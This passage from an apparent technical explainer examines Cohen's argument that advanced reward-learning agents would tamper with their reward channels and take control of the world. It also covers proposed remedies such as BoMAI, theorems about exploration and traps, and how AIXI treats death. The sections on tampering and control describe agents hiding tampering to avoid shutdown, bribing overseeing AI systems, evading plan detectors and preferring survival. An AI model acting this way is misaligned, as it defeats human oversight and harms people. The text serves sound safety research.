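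In that test, the agent would receive the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis. No test can give the opposite result, because every reward the agent observes has passed through the channel. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers could run the test themselves during training and tell the agent that a reward read from the paper does not count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal to tell it so, such as a button they press whenever a reward is false. The camera hypothesis would still fit all the data if it said that reward is what the camera reads except when someone presses the button. This exception makes the hypothesis longer, and Cohen thought it worth studying whether designers could add enough such complications to make the agent ignore the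 camera hypothesis altogether.

### The assumptions that lead to tampering

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. People have thought of the camera hypothesis, so the agent will too. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen repeats the paper's example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent would be unlikely to do better than a human therapist unless it were at least as good as the therapist at guessing the causes of the depression.

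Assumption 2 is that the agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Testing two hypotheses isn't worthwhile if one is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. It is worthwhile if the two are comparably plausible, the test takes little effort and the agent has a long future ahead of it. Cohen expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that reason this way, but he doesn't claim that every advanced agent must. He has designed a pessimistic agent that does not, and an agent held close to human behaviour may not either.

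Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large bias in favour of the box hypothesis. Whether this holds depends on the setting. For an agent that has only seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far shorter than "I am on Earth, where a computer simulates chess games, and reward comes from the memory cell that records who won". Such an agent would never test the longer hypothesis, and might have no way to do so by moving pieces. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so a hypothesis about the camera needs little extra description.

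Operators could keep their agents in small artificial worlds, as DeepMind did with AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen answers that people had to identify that problem and set it up. An agent advanced enough to be dangerous could find such problems better than its operators, so they would have little reason to confine it to a single problem. This is a forecast about incentives, and regulation or caution could prove it wrong.

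Assumption 4 is that the agent can run a test that sacrifices little reward. Cohen puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this, because they must show that no such test exists among all the things the agent could do. He doubts that human operators could block every such test a brilliant agent might invent.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the box hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the camera hypothesis and the agent considers no others. The odds are then 1,024 to 1, so the camera hypothesis has a credence of 1/1,025. The box normally shows 0.9, and the agent could hold up a sheet of paper that says 1. If the camera hypothesis is true, this gains the agent 0.1 per step for the remaining $T$ steps of its life. The test costs 1 unit of reward in lost time and effort, whichever hypothesis is true. Testing pays when

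$$\frac{1}{1{,}025} \times 0.1 \times T > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } T > 10{,}250$$

If a step lasts one second, 10,250 steps take less than three hours. An agent with a longer future than that should run the test, even though it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the test will fail.

Now let the box hypothesis be $b$ bits shorter, the cost of the test $c$ and the gain per step $g$. The test pays when $gT > c\,(2^b + 1)$, so to deter it the designers need a bias of about

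$$b \approx \log_2 \frac{gT}{c}$$

bits. Each doubling of the agent's horizon calls for only one more bit.

| Steps ahead | At one step per second | Bias needed to deter the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,250 | about 3 hours | 10 bits |
| 1 million | about 12 days | 17 bits |
| 1 billion | about 32 years | 27 bits |
| 1 trillion | about 32,000 years | 37 bits |

The bias needed to deter the test grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps the agent has left. A small bias will therefore not deter an agent that plans far ahead, but a bias of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would deter any agent with fewer than about $10^{31}$ steps to go. The argument thus requires the two hypotheses to be almost equally simple, and nobody has measured their lengths in a real system. Theory does not settle the difference in length either, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.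 Cohen defends assumption 3 on practical grounds, arguing that an agent that dismisses hypotheses people find reasonable is dogmatic, and that this would probably make it less competent elsewhere.

The example assumes that the test loses the agent a fixed amount of reward, but people who catch an agent covering its camera may switch it off, and then it loses everything it would have earned later. That loss grows with $T$, just as the gain does, so a longer horizon no longer makes the test more worthwhile. In the example, an agent that would lose 0.9 per step if shut down should run the test only if the chance of shutdown is below about 1 in 9,000. So the agent needs a test that people will not notice or will not mind. An agent with many ways to act probably has such a test, but the argument depends heavily on the word "cheap" in assumption 4.

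### From tampering to control

Suppose the agent has run the test and now maximises what the camera reads. It could tape a sheet of paper over the lens, but that would work only until somebody removed the paper and shut the agent down. An agent with a long horizon therefore does better if it first makes sure nobody can do this.

An interviewer asked Cohen why the agent would not just hack the memory cell that stores its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it would have to do both, because a hacked memory cell would give the agent no reward once people had switched off the computer. According to Cohen, an agent that expects to lose a conflict with people will avoid doing anything that looks bad. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it were stronger.

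Things other than people could also threaten the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, describes an agent that can always use more energy to strengthen the defences around its sensors, for instance against a comet. Suppose that more defences raise the probability of a million years of maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. At one unit of reward per second, that small improvement adds about 28 million units of expected reward. Using the energy doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to leave any for people, who need it to grow food.

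Assumptions 1 to 4 lead only to the conclusion that the agent interferes with its reward, which might be no worse than a broken machine with paper over its lens. Concluding that the interference would be catastrophic requires two more assumptions.

Assumption 5 is that if we cannot conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough ways to act. Permanently taking control of the reward channel is one such achievement. The assumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an achievement is impossible, and it weakens as the agent's options shrink. An agent that can only print text has fewer options than one with robots, but it can still try to persuade a reader to run a program.

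Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game that it is possible to win. Here, the agent competes with people, the suboptimal players, for energy and infrastructure. In Cohen's essay, "sufficiently advanced" means capable of taking over the world if it wanted to, so the assumption is close to true by definition. It is uncertain whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen does not say when it might happen, and does not expect human-level systems to be dangerous in this way, except by helping to create stronger ones.

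The argument also depends heavily on a long horizon and exact maximisation. An agent that stopped improving its defences once it was 99.9999 per cent sure of its reward would not take most of the world's energy. Cohen concedes that a powerful agent might also seek control under the box hypothesis, but it would use that control to raise a number that by assumption tracks how good the world is.

Cohen thinks other AI systems could not keep the agent in check if they are also trained by reward. A very advanced agent could offer the systems overseeing it maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering, and by assumptions 1 to 4 they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could make a similar deal, since the same defences would protect both their channels. He is no more hopeful about a detector that reads the agent's plans. Suppose the designers never give a reward above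 0.9, and forbid any plan in which the agent predicts a higher one. If the agent learns to avoid setting off the detector, it will tamper only in ways that keep its predicted reward within the limit.

The essay also assigns numbers to the assumptions, which concern extremely advanced agents with long horizons whose builders do not try to prevent the argument from applying to them. Cohen deliberately chose values that favour human survival.

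| Assumption | The failure he considers | Probability he gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good hypotheses | Fails for at least 5% of these agents | 10% |
| 2. Rational learning | Fails for at least 40% | 40% |
| 3. No large bias | Fails for at least 35% | 25% |
| 4. Cheap test | Fails for at least 30% | 30% |
| 5. Control is possible | Fails for at least 10% | 15% |
| 6. The agent wins | Fails for at least 1% | 5% |

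He estimates a 10 per cent chance that each of these agents violates at least one assumption. After adding other routes to safety, such as well-enforced laws, he puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements and don't follow from the theory. The table is more useful for showing that he thinks assumptions 2 to 4 are the weakest part of the argument.

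### Does training by reward produce an agent that seeks it?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained system does not aim at reward. One of Cohen's interviewers explained the idea by analogy with dog breeding. Suppose a breeder takes ten puppies from a litter, breeds from the one that is best at a trick, and repeats this for many generations. The dogs get better at the trick, but no dog learns that anyone was selecting for it. Training by reward likewise adjusts a network towards behaviour that scored well, and the resulting network may contain no representation of reward.

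Cohen's main reply is to consider an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. The agent cannot know in advance what each new game rewards. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, try things out, and then exploit what it has found. The argument is the same whether we say this agent "wants reward" or "wants a high score", because it can interfere with its view of the score. Likewise, "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, which has an enormous bias towards one hypothesis.

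The reply works for tasks of that kind, but it doesn't establish that a trained system will treat reward this way in every setting. Cohen also argues that an agent which uses the strategy in new games would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. That is plausible if the agent keeps receiving reward. If training has ended and reward no longer arrives, the agent has no such observation to test or seize, and Cohen accepts that an agent which has stopped learning cannot run the experiment. But he expects continued learning to be too useful for most developers to give up. Even with its network's weights fixed, a chatbot could still take a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence about its goal and look for other ways to receive that message.

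People seem to be a counterexample, because dopamine plays a part in how we learn, yet most of us do not spend our lives trying to maximise it. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate drives such as sexual attraction, which comes before any experience that could have rewarded it. But the critics' account of the brain includes hard-wired reward circuits, so innate drives do not refute that account as simply as he suggests.

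A similar objection starts from evolution, which selected us for reproductive success without making most people care about it directly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen points out that evolution is slow and selects only on actual events, so it has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in situations that have not occurred and correct it wherever it fails to earn reward. This suggests that better algorithms will bring systems closer to the theory's reward maximiser, though it doesn't show how close current systems are.

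### Reward as a signal

After AIXI Labs announced itself in 2026, a commenter raised a different objection to the argument. The commenter said that developers use reward to communicate what they want, but the standard theory of reinforcement learning leaves out this purpose and defines success as collecting reward, so it is no surprise that its ideal learners ignore what developers want. In the commenter's view, developers actually need to build a learner for which reward works as a signal. After all, people know that their eyes and ears can mislead them, and they still learn what others want.

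The commenter added that developers already have a partial solution. They first pretrain a system on a large body of shared data, which may make its later behaviour easier to predict. They then use reinforcement learning in separate episodes, which are fairly easy to judge, and keep the reward channel reasonably secure. This method solves the communication problem, so developers have reason to keep it, and they will move to longer horizons only if a method that uses them solves the problem too.

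AIXI Labs holds that agents which learn continually over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concedes that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. There is less disagreement about present-day agents than it seems. An agent that cares only about a short episode may violate assumption 4, because a test takes up a larger share of the time that matters to it. With 100 steps left, the agent in the worked example could gain at most 10 from tampering, or 0.01 in expectation, so it would not give up 1 unit of reward to run the test.

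But the threshold falls in proportion to the reward the agent gives up to run the test. If it gives up only 0.001, the test is worthwhile after 11 steps. Short episodes are therefore a better defence against a takeover, which takes time, than against tampering. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that optimises only the next hour of reward taking over the world, but he warns that it might break the clock that ends the hour. The protection from a short episode then depends on how long it takes to break the clock.

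*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that OpenAI agents which attacked another company during a test "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automated scorer worked. This apparent interest in the scorer does not show that the agents valued reward for its own sake or would secure it against people. METR also cautions that its data were incomplete and that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

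### Can a design remove the incentive?

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter have tried to change what the agent maximises. In one of their models, the agent receives the reward

$$r = d_s\big(u^*(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $u^*(s)$ is its true value, and $d_s$ is the distortion the channel applies in that state. An ordinary reward maximiser looks for a state in which $d_s$ turns every value into 1. Everitt and Hutter want an agent that treats $r$ as evidence about $u^*$, maximises its best estimate of $u^*$, and avoids actions that would corrupt the evidence. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are similar, since they apply to the agent's model of the world rather than directly to its inputs.

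In later work with colleagues, Everitt and Hutter developed design principles under which tampering no longer helps the agent achieve its goal. One is that the agent should judge every plan by its current reward function. A robot whose function counts diamonds could rewrite it to count rocks, which are easier to find. But that plan would yield fewer diamonds, so the robot, judging by its current function, has no reason to carry it out. This remains true however capable the robot becomes, whereas most safeguards work only until the agent is clever enough to get round them.

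Cohen accepts little of this in his essay. If the agent already knows its reward function, he argues, it doesn't need to model that function as something it could change, so the problem of rewriting it hardly arises. He sees the danger in the function's inputs, because the robot can leave its function alone and arrange to see diamonds that do not exist, or build other agents that arrange it. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, and Cohen objects that their remedy works only if the designers supply an accurate model of the environment, which they can do for chess but not for the world. An agent that has to learn its model from experience faces the original problem again. If "the camera reads 1" is among the utility functions it considers, its past rewards fit that one as well as the intended one.

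Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) accept that the agent will maximise reward, but they restrict what it can affect. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic AI". The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, where the agent can only display text and the operator gives the rewards. The agent maximises the reward of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It can use what it learned in earlier episodes, but it does not try to increase the reward in later ones. It might flatter or deceive the operator, but events outside the room after the episode ends cannot increase the reward it is maximising.

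This design is meant to make assumption 5 fail. If the room is sealed, there may be a theoretical argument that the agent cannot take control of the world within an episode, and tripwires can end the episode early if the seal is threatened. The drawback is that the outside world benefits only from what the operator learns in the room and takes outside. Cohen expects few developers to accept this limit without regulation.

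A sealed room is not enough on its own, because the agent still has to learn where reward comes from. Past data cannot distinguish "reward is what the operator enters" from, say, "reward is what the computer's records will show next year". An agent that acted on the second hypothesis would have a reason to influence people outside, through advice that the operator carries out of the room. The guarantee therefore assumes that, among models that predict reward accurately, those that make reward depend on the outside world are more complex than the true one, by whatever measure the agent's prior penalises. This is plausible, since such models have to simulate more of the world, but assumption 3 rules out this kind of bias in ordinary agents. Even if those models are more complex, the guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies only once the agent has learned enough to discard the wrong models.

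## Must a learning agent take irreversible risks to learn the best policy?

An agent explores when it tries an action because the result is uncertain, such as covering its camera to see what happens to its reward. Every learning agent has to explore to some extent, and some experiments do irreversible damage. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover its former prospects. Most reinforcement learning theory leaves out traps.

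### Why textbooks assume that mistakes can be undone

The usual textbook model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Theorists often also assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a weaker condition that is often enough, namely that the agent can get from any state to the states in which the best policy operates.

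Without such an assumption, no learning algorithm can guarantee much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it could go back, it would try both. Suppose that recovering from a mistake takes at most 100 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent makes 50 mistakes while it learns. The mistakes then reduce its total reward by at most 5,000, or an average of 0.005 per step over a million steps.

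This reasoning fails when a mistake can be permanent. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The direct route averages more per trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it earns about 8,900 points on average before someone destroys it. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips.

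### What asymptotic optimality requires

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, looked for a standard that makes sense when the environment could be any computable one, traps included. Scale values to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means maximum reward at every future step. Let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ in the class,

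$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has entered an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for learners in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues object that a standard that does not count past catastrophes is unsuitable when the stakes are high, because a vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

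Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets even this forgiving standard, weak asymptotic optimality, but Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least when the discounting is computable. In the first environment in their proof, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". They then construct a second environment in which a long enough run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so its observations and rewards are the same in both environments, and it never gets the larger reward.

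A randomised policy can avoid this problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted. Its probability of exploring goes to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

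A simple exploration schedule would not ensure that the agent explores enough. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chances of taking it are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so the agent takes the opportunity only once on average, however long it runs.

### The exploration theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this kind of optimality has a price. Their main theorem has two conditions:

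- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities, and the true environment belongs to that class.
- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1.

Then for every event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible.

Here, an event is accessible infinitely often if some situation that a program can recognise recurs for ever, and in that situation some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the recurring situation must take up a positive share of all steps.

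The title refers to the case where $E$ is the agent's own destruction. The agent is then either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated, on the grounds that an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself must have lost many ordinary abilities. But the formal condition also covers milder outcomes, such as the operators removing the danger or the agent becoming steadily harder to destroy. If successive attempts carried risks of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, destruction would count as inaccessible, and the agent could make every attempt with a better than even chance of surviving them all. $E$ could also be a disaster that harms people and leaves the agent intact.

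The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has endless opportunities to pull a certain lever.

1. Assume, for contradiction, that it pulls the lever only $n$ times in the true environment $\mu$.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until pull number $n + 1$, and gives a reward of 1 for ever after that. A program that can run $\mu$ and count pulls can also run $\nu$, so $\nu$ is computable.
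3. The agent never makes pull $n + 1$, so its experience is the same in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, and so is its behaviour.
4. In $\nu$, the agent could get a value of 1 by pulling the lever at its next opportunity. The value it actually gets stays below 1 by some margin, because $\mu$ contains no heaven. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in $\nu$, which contradicts the first condition.

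The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often and, by induction, the same holds for any computable sequence of actions. If each attempt brings about $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $E$ still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Step 4 depends on the "no heaven" condition, because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain from another experiment. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far, including Inq, try everything whether or not the condition holds.

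In a simulation, Inq and two weakly optimal agents explored a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. All three explored until they fell into traps. This is only an illustration, since the programs approximated the agents roughly and planned six steps ahead.

### A lever that may end everything

Suppose an agent receives 0.5 per step and finds a new lever. Each pull has a probability $q$ of ending all reward for good. The agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that a pull it survives will raise its reward to 1 for ever, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that the lever never does anything useful. If we ignore the time a pull takes, its value is

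$$(1-q)\,(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.55\,(1-q)$$

and the value of leaving the lever alone is 0.5. With $q = 0.01$, pulling is worth 0.5445, so a Bayesian agent pulls. With $q = 0.1$, pulling is worth 0.495, so it declines. If it pulls once, survives and sees no change, it concludes that the lever is useless and never touches it again.

An asymptotically optimal agent must pull eventually in both cases. If it never did, it would fail in the computable environment where the first pull brings a reward of 1 for ever. If the first pull changes nothing, the agent must still try again, because there is another environment where the second pull brings the reward, and another where the hundredth does. If the lever is useless, the agent keeps pulling until it is destroyed. With $q = 0.01$, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is about 37 per cent, and of surviving 1,000 about 1 in 23,000. With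 $q = 0.1$, the chance is below 1 per cent after 44 pulls.

The theorem does not set a time by which any of this must happen. An agent that pulls the lever with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ will pull it an average of about 28 times in its first trillion steps. Its eventual destruction is certain, but its chance of surviving that long is about 75 per cent if $q = 0.01$ and about 6 per cent if $q = 0.1$. A proof about the infinite future is therefore a poor guide to the risk over a realistic lifetime, which depends on how quickly the agent cuts back its exploration.

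### What to give up

One reply is to make the textbook assumption true by building an environment where mistakes are recoverable. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Developers can try to do the same with simulators, sealed laboratories and regular resets. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the outside world that its training didn't contain, so it would need to have already learned which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

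Another reply is to give up asymptotic optimality and rely on a prior to settle which risks are worth taking, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable that AIXI may decide further exploration isn't worth the risk. But a Bayesian agent can stop exploring even where there is no danger. In one of their examples, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that this step never comes, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second button at the start is worthwhile, because a policy that does so is worth 0.5875 and one that never tries it is worth 0.5. But if the agent tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the button will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent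 never tries again. If the button starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

An agent that relies on its prior also takes whatever risks are worthwhile under that prior. If the agent in the lever example gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that the lever helps, it pulls whenever $q$ is below $p/(1+p)$. That threshold is about 1 per cent for $p = 0.01$, 9 per cent for $p = 0.1$ and 33 per cent for $p = 0.5$. The agent has no data from the lever until it pulls, so its estimates of $p$ and $q$ depend on its prior and on what it has learned elsewhere. The designers might consider even a 1 per cent risk of destruction unacceptable, but the agent counts destruction only as lost reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that a prior can steer AIXI into traps as well as away from them. More experience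 does not necessarily correct this because, as Leike and Hutter observe, AIXI explores too little to remove its prior's bias, and the dogmatic prior is the extreme case.

The agent can also leave exploration to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can act in its place. The agent then learns about unfamiliar actions from what the mentor tries. It is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, because the mentor may never try an action that would have brought more reward.

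### An agent that is merely very good

Whether the theorem matters for an agent that is very good but not asymptotically optimal depends on what "very good" means. If it means a high average score across environments, weighted by a prior, the theorem doesn't apply. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score under its own prior, yet it isn't asymptotically optimal. Environments with little weight hardly affect the score, so an agent can ignore many levers that are unlikely to help and lose almost none of its score. In the lever example with $q = 0.1$, refusing to pull even raises the agent's expected reward. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any sufficiently intelligent agent will experiment until it destroys itself.

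Requiring the agent to be only "very good" hardly helps if the guarantee must still hold in every computable environment. Suppose the agent must come within 0.4 of the best achievable value in the long run. If it kept collecting 0.5 per step, it would fall 0.5 short in the environment where the next pull brings a reward of 1 for ever, so by the same proof it must keep pulling. It can stop only if it is allowed to fall short by 0.5 or more. The danger therefore comes much more from requiring the agent to do well in *every* environment than from requiring it to be perfect.

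The result is also relevant to reward tampering. A large enough prior bias against the camera hypothesis can deter AIXI from testing it, but can only delay testing by a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the opportunity keeps arising and the environment contains no heaven, that agent will test the hypothesis infinitely often, however unlikely it considers the hypothesis to be.

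## Will an agent protect itself, and can it understand that it is part of the world?

An agent collects no more reward once someone has switched it off, so people often conclude that any capable agent will try to survive, whatever its goal. To examine that claim for AIXI, we need a way to represent the agent's death. The universal mixture is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations and rewards can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall could represent the probability of death.

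### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If the environment returns nothing, the agent has no new history from which to choose an action, and the interaction stops. In environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of death is

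$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where $e$ runs over every observation and reward that could come next. If their probabilities add up to 0.98, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of dying at this step.

A more familiar model of death is a trap that returns the same observation and a reward of 0 forever. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in both models, because neither a missing future nor a future of zero rewards adds anything to the total. An agent with no concept of death will therefore act as if death had a value of zero.

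If death is worth 0, whether an agent prefers to live depends on the reward it expects from living. An agent that expects 0.6 if it lives prefers to live. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −0.4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

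In standard reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies rank, because every policy gains the same amount. The ranking can change when some policies keep the agent alive for longer. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the value of a policy $\pi$ by $c \times D^\pi$, where $D^\pi$ is the number of steps the agent can expect to survive, with later steps discounted. Subtracting a constant therefore lowers the value of a long-lived policy more than that of a short-lived one.

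Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which action the agent prefers, even if all the rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The dangerous action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4, and the values become 0.4 and about 0.47, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action.

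Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safeguard. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is worth exactly 0, and no policy can be worth more, even one that gives the agent complete control of its reward channel. Such an agent would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. The agent would have no reason to avoid harming anything nearby in the process.

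### Survival makes the agent more confident

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, leaving no chance of death. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, it considers the safe version more likely relative to the risky one.

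Suppose the risky environment has a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent at each step, and the program for the safe twin is ten bits longer. The odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the risky environment, and each step the agent survives multiplies them by 0.99. After about 690 steps the two are equally probable. After about 1,380 steps the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe twin, and an agent that considers only these two environments estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 in 100,000, when the true chance in the risky environment is still 1 in 100. Only about one agent in a million survives that long in the risky environment, and all those survivors hold this false belief.

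Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along the course of action it takes, for as long as it survives. The updating is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but the agent never sees its own death, the one event that would count in favour of a risky environment. An observer who had seen only this agent would reach the same conclusion, but an observer can also watch other agents die.

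This makes AIXI less cautious only about risks it has taken and survived, not about dangers it has always avoided. In another example, one action is perfectly safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the hypotheses that the jump is lethal and that it is harmless predict the same experience, and their relative odds never change. AIXI therefore "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

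### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program in the mixture may stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, and then we learn nothing from it about what will happen next. So they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers a family of probability distributions instead of one, and each distribution divides the missing probability among the possible futures differently.

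The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, gives the lowest expected utility in that family. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

For each level $b$, take the probability that $\nu$ guarantees to a utility of at least $b$, then add these up over all levels.

Suppose an agent is in its last cycle and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A safe action pays 0.6. A risky action pays 0.9 with probability 0.5, and $\nu$ assigns the remaining 0.5 to no outcome. Under $\nu$, the risky action's reward has a guaranteed probability of 0.5 of reaching any level above 0 and up to 0.9, and 0 of reaching any higher level, so the integral is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Treating the missing probability as death gives the same value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values always agree when 0 is the lowest possible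 reward, because the worst future is then one without any further reward.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst possible reward falls from 0 to −1, while death is still worth 0. The table also includes normalisation, which ignores the programs that stop and rescales the rest.

| Treatment of the missing half | Risky action, rewards 0 to 1 | Choice (safe pays 0.6) | Risky action, rewards −1 to 0 | Choice (safe pays −0.4) |
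|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.45 | Safe | −0.05 | Risky |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.45 | Safe | −0.55 | Safe |
| Normalisation | 0.9 | Risky | −0.1 | Risky |

An agent that uses the Choquet integral makes the same choice on both scales, because adding a constant changes every expected utility in the family by the same amount. Designers therefore could not make this agent suicidal by shifting the scale.

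It isn't always more cautious, though. In the environment with the safe and the dangerous action, rewards are either 1 or 2, so even the worst future gives 1 per step, the same as the safe action. Always choosing the dangerous action then has a value of 4/3 and always choosing the safe one has a value of 1, so the agent chooses the dangerous one. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. How the agent treats its own end therefore depends on a convention that its experience doesn't determine.

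These questions arise from an attempt to give AIXI goals other than reward. The generalised agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. If a history can end early, the designers have to decide what each unfinished history is worth. They could, for example, give a utility of 1 to any history in which the agent prints a certain proof within 1,000 steps, whether or not the history ends early after that. An agent with this utility function has no reason to go on existing once it has printed the proof.

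The utility function has to be continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, rewards are not discounted, and first pressing a button at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press it eventually, but pressing it one step later always gives a larger reward.

### The anvil problem

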